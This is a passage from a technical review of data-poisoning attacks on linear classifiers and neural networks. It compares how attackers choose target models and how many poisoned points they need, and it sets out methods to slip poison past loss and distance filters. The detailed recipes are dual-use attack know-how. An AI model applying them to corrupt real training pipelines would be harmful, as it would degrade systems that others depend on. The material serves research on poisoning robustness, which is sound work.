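### Adding a target to the min-max attack

Koh and colleagues ran the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues with and without a target, which makes it a better test of what a target contributes. The original version, which has no target, can pick high-loss points that the trained model doesn't fit, so a loss filter removes them.

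The improved version still searches for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but only among points whose loss under the target is below a fixed limit, 0.25 in these experiments. Under the hinge loss, the target must therefore assign the point its poisoned label with a margin of at least 0.75. Early in the attack, when the current model is still close to the clean one, the search finds points where the clean model and the target strongly disagree. Fitting these points pulls the model towards the target. If the model gets close to the target, the poisoned points have a low loss and pass the loss filter.

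The attack raised test error on Enron to at least 23.7% against every filter when it used a target model, but to only 10.0% against the loss filter when it didn't. The comparison largely isolates the effect of the target, because Koh and colleagues gave both versions the same improved handling of word counts and the same repetition of poisoned points.

The target may help because it points training towards a damaging model, or because it keeps the poison's loss low enough for the poison to pass the filter. Koh and colleagues expected both effects, but the experiment doesn't separate them. That would require comparing the two versions against a victim who doesn't filter on loss. Because the experiment removes the target, it also can't show whether flipped labels are a better source of targets than some other method.

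The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first candidate target on Enron, and that target already gave 23.0% error against the filter on distance from the class average. The final figure of 23.7% is the lowest error across all five filters, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the first candidate was evidently strong. Searching over candidates probably matters more when the attack on each target is quick, as with the KKT attack.

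The improved min-max attack also works with more than two classes. A ten-class SVM may need up to 90 distinct poisoned points, and the KKT attack would have to search over every way of dividing the poison among the classes. The min-max attack avoids this search by choosing each point's label as it goes. With 3% poison on all ten MNIST digits, it raised test error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the filter on distance from the class average.

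### When the attacker knows less

All of these attacks had access to the test set that Koh and colleagues used to measure the attacks' success. The KKT attack uses it to choose which examples' labels to flip, to prune candidates by test error, and to pick the final attack by highest test loss. Some of the damage may therefore be specific to the 1,035 emails in that test set.

To check this, Koh and colleagues repeated the Enron attacks using the clean training data in place of the test set, then measured error on the real test set.

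| Attack | Attacker knows the test set | Attacker knows only the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Min-max, improved | 23.7% | 19.0% |

Every attack lost some of its effect, but the two that use a target lost less. Koh and colleagues think the influence attack overfits more because it optimises loss on the test set directly, while the other two use the test set mainly to construct the target. The right-hand column is more relevant to an indiscriminate attacker, who wants errors on future data and not on one known sample. In that column, the KKT attack still produced between five and six times the clean error.

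The recipe works somewhat differently in this setting because each flipped example is a copy of a clean one that is still in the training set. With $r=1$, the hinge losses of the original and its flipped copy add up to exactly 2 for any margin between $-1$ and 1. The pair therefore doesn't push the model toward either label, and the example in effect drops out of training unless its margin is outside that range. The wrong label outweighs the right one only with two or more flipped copies. An attacker with separate validation data from the same distribution would avoid this, and Koh and colleagues expect such data to give a stronger attack than reusing the training set.

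The attacks also depend on knowing how the victim trains. Koh and colleagues built attacks for one strength of regulariser and tested them on victims who used others. When the victim used the filter on distance from the class average and a regulariser a tenth as strong as the attacker had assumed, test error was below 10% under the influence attack but still reached 22% under the min-max attack. Stronger regularisation generally made victims with this filter more vulnerable, probably because a heavily regularised model has less freedom to fit the poisoned and clean points at the same time.

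A wrong guess about the loss function or the training algorithm hurt the attacker more. Koh and colleagues tested attacks designed for an exactly trained SVM on a victim who used logistic loss and on another who made a single pass through the data. The attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters, but the loss filter reduced their damage considerably. The target model can guarantee that the poison will have a low loss only if the victim ends up with a similar model. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to set a stricter limit on the poison's loss than the filter seems to require.

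Koh and colleagues consider it a limitation that both attacks rely on a target, because the flipped-label heuristic might fail against more sophisticated defences. The attacks were also less effective on MNIST 1-7 and Dogfish than on Enron and IMDB. The method assumes that attacker and victim can both find the parameters with the lowest training loss. That holds for linear models with convex losses, but a neural network trained from a different random starting point may end up with different parameters. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would still work on neural networks.

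## Preferring targets that fit the clean data well (2021)

Koh and colleagues argued informally that their recipe keeps a target's clean loss low, which leaves the poison with less to offset. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a bound that supports preferring such targets. The better a target fits the clean data, the fewer poisoned points the attacker needs to guarantee getting close to it. They also changed the recipe to produce targets with lower clean loss, and counted how many fewer poisoned points the attack then needed. The final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021.

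### Adding one point at a time

Given a target $\theta^*$, the attacker repeats two steps. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poisoned points added so far, then adds the admissible point whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target. Fitting this point pulls the next model towards the target. The improved min-max attack by Koh and colleagues is similar, but it limits the loss under the target to a fixed value instead of subtracting it.

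The largest remaining excess also measures how far a model $\theta$ still is from the target:

$$d(\theta)=\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta^*;x,y)\bigr].$$

The attacker can stop once $d$ falls below a threshold, whereas the KKT attack requires them to fix the number of points in advance. On MNIST 1-7, Suya and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. At that distance, an SVM can disagree with the target only about images whose margin under the target is between $-0.1$ and 0.1, provided both labels are admissible for them. The two models should therefore have similar test error unless many images lie that close to the boundary.

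For an SVM, the difference between two hinge losses is piecewise linear, so a solver can find the best poisoning point exactly. With logistic loss, the attacker has to search by gradient descent and may miss it. In the SVM experiments on MNIST 1-7, the model trained on the poisoned data moved steadily towards the target as the number of poisoning points grew, while the KKT attack did not converge reliably.

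### The bound on the remaining distance

Let $S(\theta)$ be the total loss on the clean data, without the regulariser, and let $\theta_t$ be the model that the attacker trains just before choosing the $t$-th poisoned point. Theorem 1 limits the smallest distance among the first $T$ of these models:

$$\min_{1\le t\le T} d(\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha(T)+S(\theta^*)-S(\theta_c)}{\gamma\,T}.$$

The terms on the right have the following meanings:

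- $T$ is the number of poisoned points. More points bring the attacker closer.
- $S(\theta^*)-S(\theta_c)$ is the target's excess clean loss, meaning how much worse it fits the clean data than the clean model does.
- $\alpha(T)$ is the regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning, which studies decisions made one round at a time. It limits how much more loss a sequence of models can accumulate than the best single model chosen with hindsight. Here it grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$, so $\alpha(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero.
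- $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the target, the regulariser and the learning task.

The proof treats the clean data as an opening round and each poisoned point as one more round. In every later round, the current model's loss exceeds the target's by $d(\theta_t)$, apart from the regulariser, because the attacker chose the point that makes this gap largest. In the opening round, the target's loss is higher, by its excess clean loss. The regret bounds how much the total loss of the sequence of models can exceed that of any fixed model, including the target. The gaps therefore sum to at most the excess clean loss plus the regret, with $\gamma$ absorbing the regulariser. At least one of the $T$ gaps is no larger than their average.

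The attack can therefore get arbitrarily close to any target that some training set would produce, if the attacker can add enough points. The number of points that guarantees getting within a fixed distance of the target grows with the target's excess clean loss. Suya and colleagues conclude that if several targets satisfy the attacker's goal, the attacker should prefer the one with the lowest clean loss.

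The bound can be much larger than the number of points actually needed. Suppose the total loss on the clean data is 2,250 for the target and 500 for the clean model. Even with zero regret and $\gamma=1$, the bound requires 17,500 points to guarantee a distance of 0.1. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues used only 2,170 points to get that close to a target with a clean loss of about 2,250.

A smaller guaranteed number of poisoning points doesn't prove that a target takes fewer points to reach, because the bound might just be tighter for that target. But the lower bound that Suya and colleagues proved on the number of points any attack needs also falls as the target's excess clean loss falls, as long as a single point can still give the target the same advantage over the clean model.

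### The size of the target's weights

The numerator in the appendix proof has an extra term that the stated theorem omits. In the notation used for the regulariser so far, it is

$$\frac{n\lambda}{2}\bigl(\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2-\lVert\theta_c\rVert^2\bigr).$$

With this term included, the excess is measured on the whole quantity that training minimises, not just the loss. It can't be negative, because the clean model minimises that quantity. Without the term, the theorem would make a target with large weights look easier to reach than it is. Such a target could even have a lower clean loss than the clean model, because the clean model gives up some fit to keep its weights small.

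The regularization term can matter in practice. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, trained SVMs on the same MNIST digits with $\lambda=0.09$. With that value and 13,007 training images, raising the target's squared norm by 1 has the same effect as raising its clean loss by about 585. If the target had smaller weights than the clean model, the term would act like a reduction in clean loss.

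The norm also enters through $\gamma$. For an SVM, Suya and colleagues show that

$$\gamma\;\ge\;1-\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.09$, this gives at least 0.64 for a target of norm 2 and at least 0.19 for one of norm 3. For the same numerator, the guarantee would require more than three times as many points for the larger target. The right-hand side is never negative for a target that SVM training can produce, because such a model satisfies $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2\le1$.

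The inequality supports avoiding large weights less strongly than it may appear. It gives only the worst possible value of $\gamma$, and its derivation assumes that features can take any real value, so it doesn't directly apply to images whose pixels must lie between 0 and 1.

### Updating the model between flips

Suya and colleagues describe the original recipe as flipping the examples with the highest loss under the clean model, which is one of the two rules Koh and colleagues describe. In Suya and colleagues' improved version, the attacker tries different thresholds and numbers of copies, each time choosing high-loss examples with the latest model instead of the clean one. This alternation between training and choosing flips resembles the ALFA attack of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert.

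Suya and colleagues found by experiment that the change gives targets with about the same test error and much lower clean loss. The argument for the original recipe suggests why, once the latest model $\theta_t$ takes the place of the clean one. If the next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, minimises the same weighted sum $A+wB$ of the clean loss and the loss on the newly flipped examples, then

$$A(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;A(\theta_t)+w\,B(\theta_t).$$

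The clean loss therefore rises only a little if the latest model already fits the new flipped labels. The adaptive recipe selects examples for which this holds, because it picks those on which the latest model has a high loss with the true labels. The clean model's ranking may not select such examples once the boundary has moved.

Suppose two emails have margins of 0.3 and 0.8 under the clean model, and a first round of flips changes these to 1.5 and $-0.1$. An attacker who still uses the clean model to choose flips will flip the first email next, because it has the smaller margin under that model. Its flipped label has a hinge loss of 2.5 under the latest model, so fitting it means moving the boundary part of the way back. An attacker who uses the latest model flips the second email instead. Its flipped label has a loss of only 0.9, and fitting it better pushes the boundary further in the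 direction it was already moving.

Flips that pull in opposite directions probably add some clean loss without adding error. A model fit to all of them tends to give many clean examples small positive margins. Under the hinge loss, each of these examples adds to the clean loss even though the model still classifies it correctly.

### The comparison on MNIST 1-7

Suya and colleagues generated targets of roughly 5%, 10% and 15% test error with each recipe. They ran their own attack on all six targets until the induced SVM was within a distance of 0.1 of its target. The poison ratios in the table are calculated using the training set size of 13,007 images.

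| Nominal error | Recipe | Actual test error | Total clean loss | Points needed | Poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 6.0% | 2,254.6 | 2,170 | 16.7% |
| 5% | Adaptive | 5.1% | 1,767.1 | 1,340 | 10.3% |
| 10% | Original | 11.2% | 4,941.0 | 5,810 | 44.7% |
| 10% | Adaptive | 11.1% | 3,233.1 | 2,432 | 18.7% |
| 15% | Original | 16.7% | 5,428.4 | 6,762 | 52.0% |
| 15% | Adaptive | 15.5% | 4,641.6 | 3,206 | 24.6% |

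The adaptive recipe lowered clean loss by 22%, 35% and 14%, and the number of points by 38%, 58% and 53%.

Part of the saving at 5% and 15% may come from aiming for less damage, because the adaptive targets there have about one percentage point less test error. (The original 15% target's accuracy is one point lower in the paper's text than in its table, which would make that gap about two points.) The comparison is fairest at 10%, where the targets' errors differ by only 0.1 points and the saving is the largest of the three.

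In their main results, Suya and colleagues report somewhat lower counts for the original targets: 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points. They say the targets are the same and don't explain the difference. The figures in the comparison of recipes match those in the first version of the preprint, so the main results may come from later runs. Compared with the lower counts, the adaptive recipe needed 23%, 55% and 48% fewer points. The reduction at 5% is therefore uncertain, but the other two hardly change.

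In the MNIST 1-7 experiment, the adaptive recipe produces targets that need fewer poison points, but every target still needs a poison ratio of over 10%. An attacker limited to 3%, or 390 points, couldn't get this close to any of them with this attack.

### How well clean loss predicts the cost

Across the six targets, the lower a target's loss on the clean data, the fewer poisoning points it needed. Test error predicts the order less well, since the adaptive target with 15.5% error needed 3,206 points while the original one with 11.2% needed 5,810. An attacker who wanted at least 11% error and preferred targets with lower clean loss would have chosen a more damaging target over a milder one and needed fewer points.

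Clean loss doesn't explain the size of the reduction in poisoning points, though. The same two targets have clean losses of 4,641.6 and 4,941.0, which differ by only 6%, yet one needed 45% fewer points. Subtracting the clean model's loss, which is the same for both, can't explain this. Per unit of clean loss, the original targets needed between 0.96 and 1.25 points and the adaptive ones between 0.69 and 0.76. The adaptive recipe must change something else that affects how many points are needed.

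The norm of the target's weights is one candidate, since Suya and colleagues report the loss of these targets but not their norm. Another is the advantage that a single poisoned point can give the target. If the adaptive recipe moves the boundary in a more consistent direction, each point may push the model further in that direction. Testing these possibilities would require targets with the same clean loss but different norms or directions.

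The counts also depend on how efficient the attack is. The KKT attack used 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points to produce three models on MNIST 1-7. Suya and colleagues calculated that these models required at least 856, 4,058 and 5,031 points. Up to half of the points used for the mildest model might therefore have been unnecessary, so a difference of a few hundred points between two targets could be due to the attack's inefficiency as much as to the targets.

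All this evidence comes from one dataset, one type of model and six targets. The pattern is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could rank targets by clean loss on other data.

### Reproducing a label-flipping attack with fewer points

An attacker can also use the model produced by another attack as the target. If that attack does enough damage but uses too many poisoned points, the attacker can look for a smaller poisoned set that leads to nearly the same model. Suya and colleagues did this on MNIST 1-7 with the label-flipping attack of Koh and colleagues.

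| Desired test error | Flipped points | Optimised points | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,510 | 1,737 | 73% |
| 10% | 8,648 | 5,458 | 37% |
| 15% | 10,825 | 6,192 | 43% |

This comparison keeps the target the same and changes only the poisoned points, so it isolates the benefit of constructing those points better. The poison ratio is 50% to 83% with the flipped points and falls to between 13% and 48% with the optimised ones.

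At 10% error, switching from flipped to optimised points reduced the number of poison points needed by 3,190, and adding the adaptive target reduced it by another 3,026, so a better target helped almost as much as a better way of building the poison. At 5%, nearly all of the reduction came from optimising the points. At 15%, optimising them reduced the number by 4,633 and the adaptive target by another 2,986.

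### Later evidence on the rule

Suya and colleagues left a systematic search for targets to future work, and later attacks still chose targets by trying several candidates. In their 2023 study of linear models, Suya and colleagues reused the adaptive recipe because its targets led to higher test error than the original recipe's. They generated targets with between 5% and 70% error, ran the attacks on them and kept the best result. Lu and colleagues call flipped-label targets "rudimentary" and construct theirs differently, but they also prepare a series of targets, discard those that fail a reachability test, and keep the one that lowers validation accuracy most.

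The idea also spread to targeted poisoning. Xu and colleagues use the loss gradient at the clean model to construct parameters that misclassify a chosen test sample. The distance to these parameters helps them estimate, without running an attack, how hard the sample is to poison.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, examined the role of clean loss more directly, but for subpopulation attacks, which aim to cause errors on only one group of examples, such as people in a particular occupation. In one case on synthetic data with two features, the researchers tried to make an SVM misclassify half of a group. This took 87 poisoned points with a target model that had low clean loss, and 647 with one that had higher clean loss. They explain that the high-loss target differs from the clean model in ways that don't help the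 attacker, and the attack uses poisoned points to reproduce those differences too.

Rose and colleagues then looked for a general pattern across 12,317 groups in synthetic datasets and 2,736 groups in Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For each group, they took the smallest excess clean loss among the targets that misclassified at least half of it. This loss was strongly correlated with the number of poisoned points needed, relative to the size of the clean data. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it were not strongly correlated with that number. This shows that some groups are easier to attack than others, but not that the lowest-loss target for a given group needs the fewest poisoned points. The comparison of 87 and 647 points addresses that question, but it is a single case.

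Rose and colleagues also improved some targets after an attack. The attack stops once half of the group is misclassified, which can happen well before the model reaches the target. They took the model at that stage as a new target and ran the attack again, so that the target no longer went further than the goal required. This gave the smallest successful attack for 30% of the synthetic groups but only three of the Adult groups, and they could not explain the difference. In most cases, the number of points used was already close to the lower bound for the available targets, so they concluded that attackers have more to gain from a wider choice of targets than from a better way of reaching them. Their experiments covered only linear SVMs on fairly simple data.

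An indiscriminate attacker has less room to apply the rule. In a subpopulation attack, errors outside the group don't help the attacker, who can therefore avoid the clean loss they cause. An indiscriminate attacker wants errors everywhere, and under the hinge loss every misclassified clean example adds at least 1 to the clean loss. If a target with 11% test error on MNIST 1-7 also misclassifies 11% of the training images, its total clean loss is at least about 1,430. The original recipe's target had a loss of 4,941 and the adaptive recipe's had 3,233, so the adaptive recipe removed roughly half of the loss that the errors didn't require. Some of the remainder may be unavoidable, because the attacker can't set each image's margin separately in a linear model.

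## How much error the target itself should have

Among targets with similar test error, those that fit the clean data better tend to need fewer poisoned points, but this doesn't determine how much error the target should have. An attacker who wants a model with 10% test error could choose a target with 10% error and try to reach it fully, or choose one with 30% error and stop once the induced model's error reaches 10%. Only the induced model matters to the attacker, so a target may be useful even if the attack can't reach it.

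### Two claims for aiming higher

Koh and colleagues found in their KKT experiments that aiming for a damaging but unreachable target sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a less damaging one. They give no figures for this, and add that an ideal target would be both damaging and reachable.

The KKT attack can aim at an unreachable target because it minimises the length of the training loss's gradient at the target without requiring it to be zero. If that gradient has length $r$ and the regulariser has strength $\lambda$, the induced model's weights lie within $r/\lambda$ of the target's. With $\lambda=0.09$, the value for Enron, a gradient of length 0.045 guarantees a distance of at most 0.5. A model that close to the target could still have much less test error.

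More specifically, Suya and colleagues found in experiments with MNIST 1-7 that targets with more error than the attacker wants often need fewer poisoned points to achieve the goal, provided that their clean loss is low. In their conference talk, they also recommend targets with low clean loss and "stronger objectives". The results they give to illustrate this all use a target with 15% error, so they don't show how a target with less error and equally low clean loss would have done with the same number of points.

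### Comparing targets at equal numbers of points

The main results by Suya and colleagues allow a partial test. For each target, they recorded test accuracy after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the poisoned points their attack used. They use these figures to compare their attack with the KKT attack on the same target, but one can also compare targets by matching the numbers of points.

The table converts accuracy to test error and gives the number of poisoned points in brackets. The mild, middle and drastic targets have nominal errors of 10%, 20% and 30% on Dogfish, and 5%, 10% and 15% on MNIST 1-7. All come from the original flipped-label recipe, so their clean loss is not especially low.

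| Data and model | Mild target | Middle target | Drastic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, SVM | 10.2% (32) | 7.8% (36) | 4.3% (34) |
| Dogfish, SVM | – | 15.3% (71) | 9.3% (68) |
| Dogfish, logistic regression | 10.8% (37) | – | 7.7% (36) |
| Dogfish, logistic regression | 11.0% (62) | 14.7% (72) | 14.3% (72) |
| MNIST 1-7, SVM | 4.3% (1,042) | 4.5% (1,092) | 2.2% (1,238) |
| MNIST 1-7, logistic regression | 4.8% (756) | 6.2% (845) | 4.6% (781) |

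For the SVM on Dogfish, targets with higher error make the attack less effective. With 32 to 36 poisoning points, the 10% target does more than twice as much damage as the 30% target. The three targets rank in the same order under the KKT attack, with errors of 9.7%, 7.5% and 4.5%. That attack designs a new set of points for each budget, so the 30% target's poor result isn't just due to stopping a longer attack partway through.

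For logistic regression on the same data, aiming higher eventually helps. The 30% target gives 14.3% error after 72 points, against 11.0% for the 10% target after 62. The ten extra points don't explain the gap. The mild target's own error is 11.0%, and the attack had already produced 10.3% after 25 points, so the next 37 points added only 0.7 percentage points. At 36 or 37 points, the mild target was still ahead. The drastic target overtook it only after the mild one had little more damage to offer. (The KKT attack can't serve as a check here, because it barely damaged logistic regression with any of these targets.)

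An attacker with a fixed budget may therefore need a different target from one with a fixed goal. The next table shows roughly how many points each target needs to reach a given test error, linearly interpolated between the recorded results on either side.

| Data and model | Goal | Mild target | Middle target | Drastic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish, SVM | 10% | 29 | 47 | 70 |
| Dogfish, logistic regression | 10% | 24 | 39 | 49 |
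| MNIST 1-7, SVM | 5% | 1,350 | 1,250 | 4,330 |
| MNIST 1-7, logistic regression | 5% | Not reached after 756 | 580 | 930 |

On Dogfish, the mild target requires the least poisoning to reach 10% error with either model. On MNIST 1-7, the middle target requires less poisoning to reach 5% error. The difference for the SVM is small enough that the interpolation could account for it, but the difference is clearer for logistic regression. A target with three times the desired error never requires the least poisoning in these four cases.

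Aiming slightly past the goal helps because the attack usually stops short of its target. The nominal 10% target for the SVM on MNIST 1-7 has 11.2% error, but the induced model had only 9.8% error after 5,458 poisoning points. The last 2,183 of those points raised the error by 0.7 percentage points. An attacker who wanted exactly 10% error would still have missed it, and a target slightly beyond the goal might avoid some of the slow progress at the end.

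### Why partial progress can be worth much or nothing

An attacker who adds only some of the poisoned points needed to reach a target may raise test error very little. With the original recipe's 15% target for the SVM on MNIST 1-7, the clean model has 1.1% test error. The error was 2.2% after 1,238 poisoned points, 1.9% after 2,477 and 2.7% after 3,715, then rose to 7.3% after 4,954 and 14.1% after 6,192. The first 60% of the points produced about an eighth of the total increase. Under the KKT attack, error jumped even more sharply, from 1.7% with 4,954 points to 17.3% with 6,192.

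A two-dimensional picture helps explain how this can happen. The examples are dots on a page, and the decision boundary is a straight line through the centre, with the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other. Poisoning rotates the line, and an example becomes an error when the line passes over it.

If the examples are spread evenly in every direction around the centre, each degree of rotation misclassifies another 1/180 of them. A target rotated by 54° has 30% error, and going a third of the way towards it gives 10%, the same as a target rotated by 18° in the same direction. Up to that point, the attacker loses nothing by aiming for the 54° target, and they can continue past 10% if they have poisoning points left.

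Now suppose that the examples form two groups on opposite sides of the centre. Each group spans 60° as seen from the centre, and the clean boundary runs midway between them. The boundary can rotate by 60° without passing over any examples. If the examples are spread evenly within each group, each further degree misclassifies another 1/60 of them, so a target rotated by 78° has 30% error. An attacker who rotates the boundary three quarters of the way to that target, to 58.5°, causes no errors.

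The direction of rotation matters too. Suppose the page also has a small cluster of positive examples just above the right-hand end of the line, making up 10% of the data. Turning the line 15° anticlockwise misclassifies the whole cluster, whereas turning it clockwise moves it away from the cluster. If the drastic target requires a clockwise turn, an attacker who can turn the line only 15° gets 10% error by aiming for the mild target and none by aiming for the drastic one. With hundreds of features, two targets can differ in many more directions.

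The attacker needs poisoned points even to rotate the line through empty space. As the line approaches a group, the clean loss on that group rises before any of its examples are misclassified, and the poison has to offset that rise. A drastic target can therefore use up much of the budget without causing errors, especially if it leaves many clean examples with small positive margins.

This picture fits the late jump on MNIST 1-7, but it is only a possible explanation because Suya and colleagues don't report the angles between models or which images each model misclassifies. It also assumes that each poisoned point turns the line by a similar amount, which need not be true.

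In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, an attack lowered accuracy substantially without reaching its target. They attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, aiming for a target with accuracy 70.9 percentage points below the clean model's, and estimated that reaching it would take a poison ratio of about 115%. A ratio of only 3% still lowered accuracy by about 23 points, and 10% lowered it by about 64. When they limited the poisoned features to the range of the clean data, the drops shrank to about 11 and 27 points. An unreachable target can therefore be useful, but these results don't show whether a milder target would have done more damage at the same ratio.

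### A damaging target with low clean loss

The original 15% target on MNIST 1-7 might have failed for most of the attack because it had too much error, or because it fitted the clean data badly. A separate experiment by Suya and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. They generated a 15% target with the adaptive recipe, which keeps clean loss lower, and attacked the SVM at fixed poison ratios. With 1,951 poisoning points, a ratio of 15%, the test error was 11.4%, whereas the original 15% target had produced only 1.9% with 2,477 points.

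Suya and colleagues don't compare these results, but the settings appear to match. In both experiments, they ran their own attack on a linear SVM with the same training images and the same clean test error. Both experiments limited pixel values to between 0 and 1, and neither victim filtered the data. They don't state the regulariser's strength for either experiment, so it may differ.

The two targets may differ in test error by about one percentage point. Suya and colleagues also give two different totals for the original target's points, so 40% of the total is either 2,477 or 2,705. Using the larger figure would only make that target look worse. Neither discrepancy is likely to explain a sixfold difference in error.

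The adaptive target also did better than the original targets with lower error at similar budgets. The adaptive 15% target gave 11.4% error after 1,951 points, while the original 10% target gave 7.9% after 2,183. The advantage disappeared with small budgets. The adaptive target gave 3.8% error after 650 points, while the original 5% target gave 3.9% after 695. Low clean loss seems to have kept the higher-error target from doing worse even at this early stage, but the higher target error had not yet helped much.

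Comparing two adaptive targets would be a fairer test of aiming past the goal. The attack needed 2,432 points to get close to the adaptive 10% target, which has 11.1% error. The adaptive 15% target led to slightly more error with 20% fewer points. This supports the claim by Suya and colleagues, but the attack may have passed 10% error long before it got close to the milder target. For logistic regression on Dogfish, it passed 10% after about 24 of the 62 points.

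Suya and colleagues also tried targets that went beyond the attacker's goal in subpopulation attacks on the Adult census data. The goal was to misclassify every test example in a chosen group. Because no target can have more than 100% error, they chose targets with a higher loss on the group's training examples, while keeping the loss on the full clean dataset relatively low. For one group, the SVM misclassified every test example in the group after 1,252 poisoned points. With an ordinary 100%-error target for what appears to be the same group, it misclassified 64.4% after about 1,120 points and 97.3% after about 1,493.

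The advantage varied between groups. For another group, the stronger target achieved complete misclassification with 1,268 points, but the ordinary target had already reached 99.3% with about 1,258. The new targets also had to have both high loss on the group and low loss elsewhere, so the experiment supports choosing targets by both measures but can't show how much each contributed.

### Comparison with attacks that have no target

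Suya and colleagues used the adaptive 15% target to compare their attack with objective-driven ones on MNIST 1-7. The min-max attack was the original version by Steinhardt and colleagues. The other three attacks are gradient-based. The table gives the resulting test errors.

| Attack | Model | 5% poison ratio | 15% poison ratio | 30% poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues, with a target | SVM | 3.8% | 11.4% | 15.7% |
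| Min-max | SVM | 3.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Biggio and colleagues | SVM | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Koh and Liang (2017) | SVM | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Suya and colleagues, with a target | Logistic regression | 3.5% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Demontis and colleagues (2019) | Logistic regression | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

At a 5% ratio, the attack with a target beat min-max by 0.8 percentage points, or about 17 of the 2,163 test images. The lead grew to 5.3 points at a 15% ratio and 8.6 at 30%. Doubling the ratio from 15% to 30% raised min-max's error by only one point, but it raised the error from the attack with a target by 4.3 points, to roughly the target's error.

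Suya and colleagues adapted the other attacks to this setting. They removed the parts of min-max and the Koh and Liang attack that evade defences, which should make both stronger against a victim with no filter. They also clipped the poisoned images to the permitted pixel range. Clipping could weaken an attack that chose its points without that limit, but they don't report the effect.

Suya and colleagues made further changes to the gradient attacks by Biggio and colleagues and by Demontis and colleagues. Both attacks use validation data, so they set aside 30% of the training images for this and let the attacker train on the other 70%. The victim still trained on all of them. To save time, they added each poisoned point 10 times in the Demontis attack and 100 times in the Biggio attack, but the Biggio attack still took three days. With 100 copies of each point, a 5% ratio amounts to only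 six or seven distinct points. They found that using 10 copies weakened the Demontis attack by at most 0.3 percentage points at ratios of 5% and 10%, but the Biggio attack was too slow to test without copies.

Min-max is therefore the most informative comparison, but it doesn't isolate the value of having a target, because the two attacks also choose their points differently. Suya and colleagues did not include the improved min-max attack that Koh and colleagues built around a target.

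The choice of target also determines which attack causes more error. With the original 10% target, the attack by Suya and colleagues caused 7.9% error after 2,183 points, compared with 6.1% after 1,951 for min-max, which uses no target. With the original 15% target, their attack caused only 2.7% after 3,715 points, while min-max caused 7.1% after 3,902.

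## Targets for neural networks made by corrupting trained weights (2020–2023)

The flipped-label recipe assumes that training has only one solution, which fails for neural networks because their training loss is not convex. Lu and colleagues instead made targets for networks by taking a model trained on clean data and changing its weights directly until it performed badly.

### Why flipped-label targets are unreliable for networks

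Anyone who trains a linear model on the clean data plus the flipped examples will get the target, but a network trained on that dataset reaches the target only if the victim also starts from the same random weights and processes the data in the same order. Two networks with different weights can also make identical predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weight vector but none of the predictions.

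The zero-gradient condition is also weaker, because poisoned data that gives a zero gradient at the target makes the target a possible stopping point, but training may stop somewhere else. For example, the single-weight loss $(\theta^2-1)^2$ has zero slope at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $1$ if it starts from $0.5$ and at $-1$ if it starts from $-0.5$, and it reaches $0$ only if it starts there.

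Lu and colleagues accept this limitation, although they mention that one could also require the target to be stable. They retrain the victim from scratch and measure its accuracy, using the same random seed for every attack. This makes the attacks comparable, but it doesn't show how much the damage varies with the seed.

In an appendix to their paper on linear models, Suya and colleagues tried to make a three-layer network misread handwritten 1s as 7s. This is a subpopulation attack, but like indiscriminate attacks, it also relies on flipped-label targets. They first ran plain label flipping four times per setting at a poison ratio of 50%. Accuracy on the 1s varied widely between runs when they changed only the initial weights. It also varied widely when they kept the initial weights and batch size fixed, because the order of the batches still changed.

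They removed these sources of randomness by training on the whole dataset at once and using the same initial weights for the target and for every model trained during the attack. Their attack still failed. The measured loss distance to the target shrank, but accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2% even at a poison ratio of 55%. They could not explain this, though they suspected a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal. Alternatively, the search may have missed the images on which the two networks differed most, in which case the true distance was larger than the measured one.

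The attack worked once it could choose only from a set of real images with wrong labels. It then clearly beat random label flipping when the attacker knew the victim's initial weights. Without that knowledge, the attack still did better than label flipping, but its results varied widely across ten seeds. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, accuracy remained erratic even with these changes.

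### Corrupting the weights directly

Lu and colleagues made their targets with a method that came from research on a different problem. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how much worse a trained network performs when its weights change slightly, as can happen when hardware is faulty or engineers store the weights at lower precision. They called such changes parameter corruption and looked for the most harmful one of a given size.

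Let $w$ be the trained weights and $a$ the change. The task is

$$\max_a\; L(w+a;D)-L(w;D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert a\rVert_p=\epsilon_a,\;\; \lVert a\rVert_0\le n.$$

The first constraint fixes the size of the change, and the second allows at most $n$ weights to change. With $p=2$ the size is the Euclidean length of $a$, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single weight.

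For a small change, the increase in loss is approximately $a^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $w$. Maximising this approximation gives a formula that needs only one gradient calculation. When all weights may change, the solutions for the two measures of size are

$$a=\epsilon_a\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\;\;(p=2),\qquad a=\epsilon_a\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\;\;(p=\infty).$$

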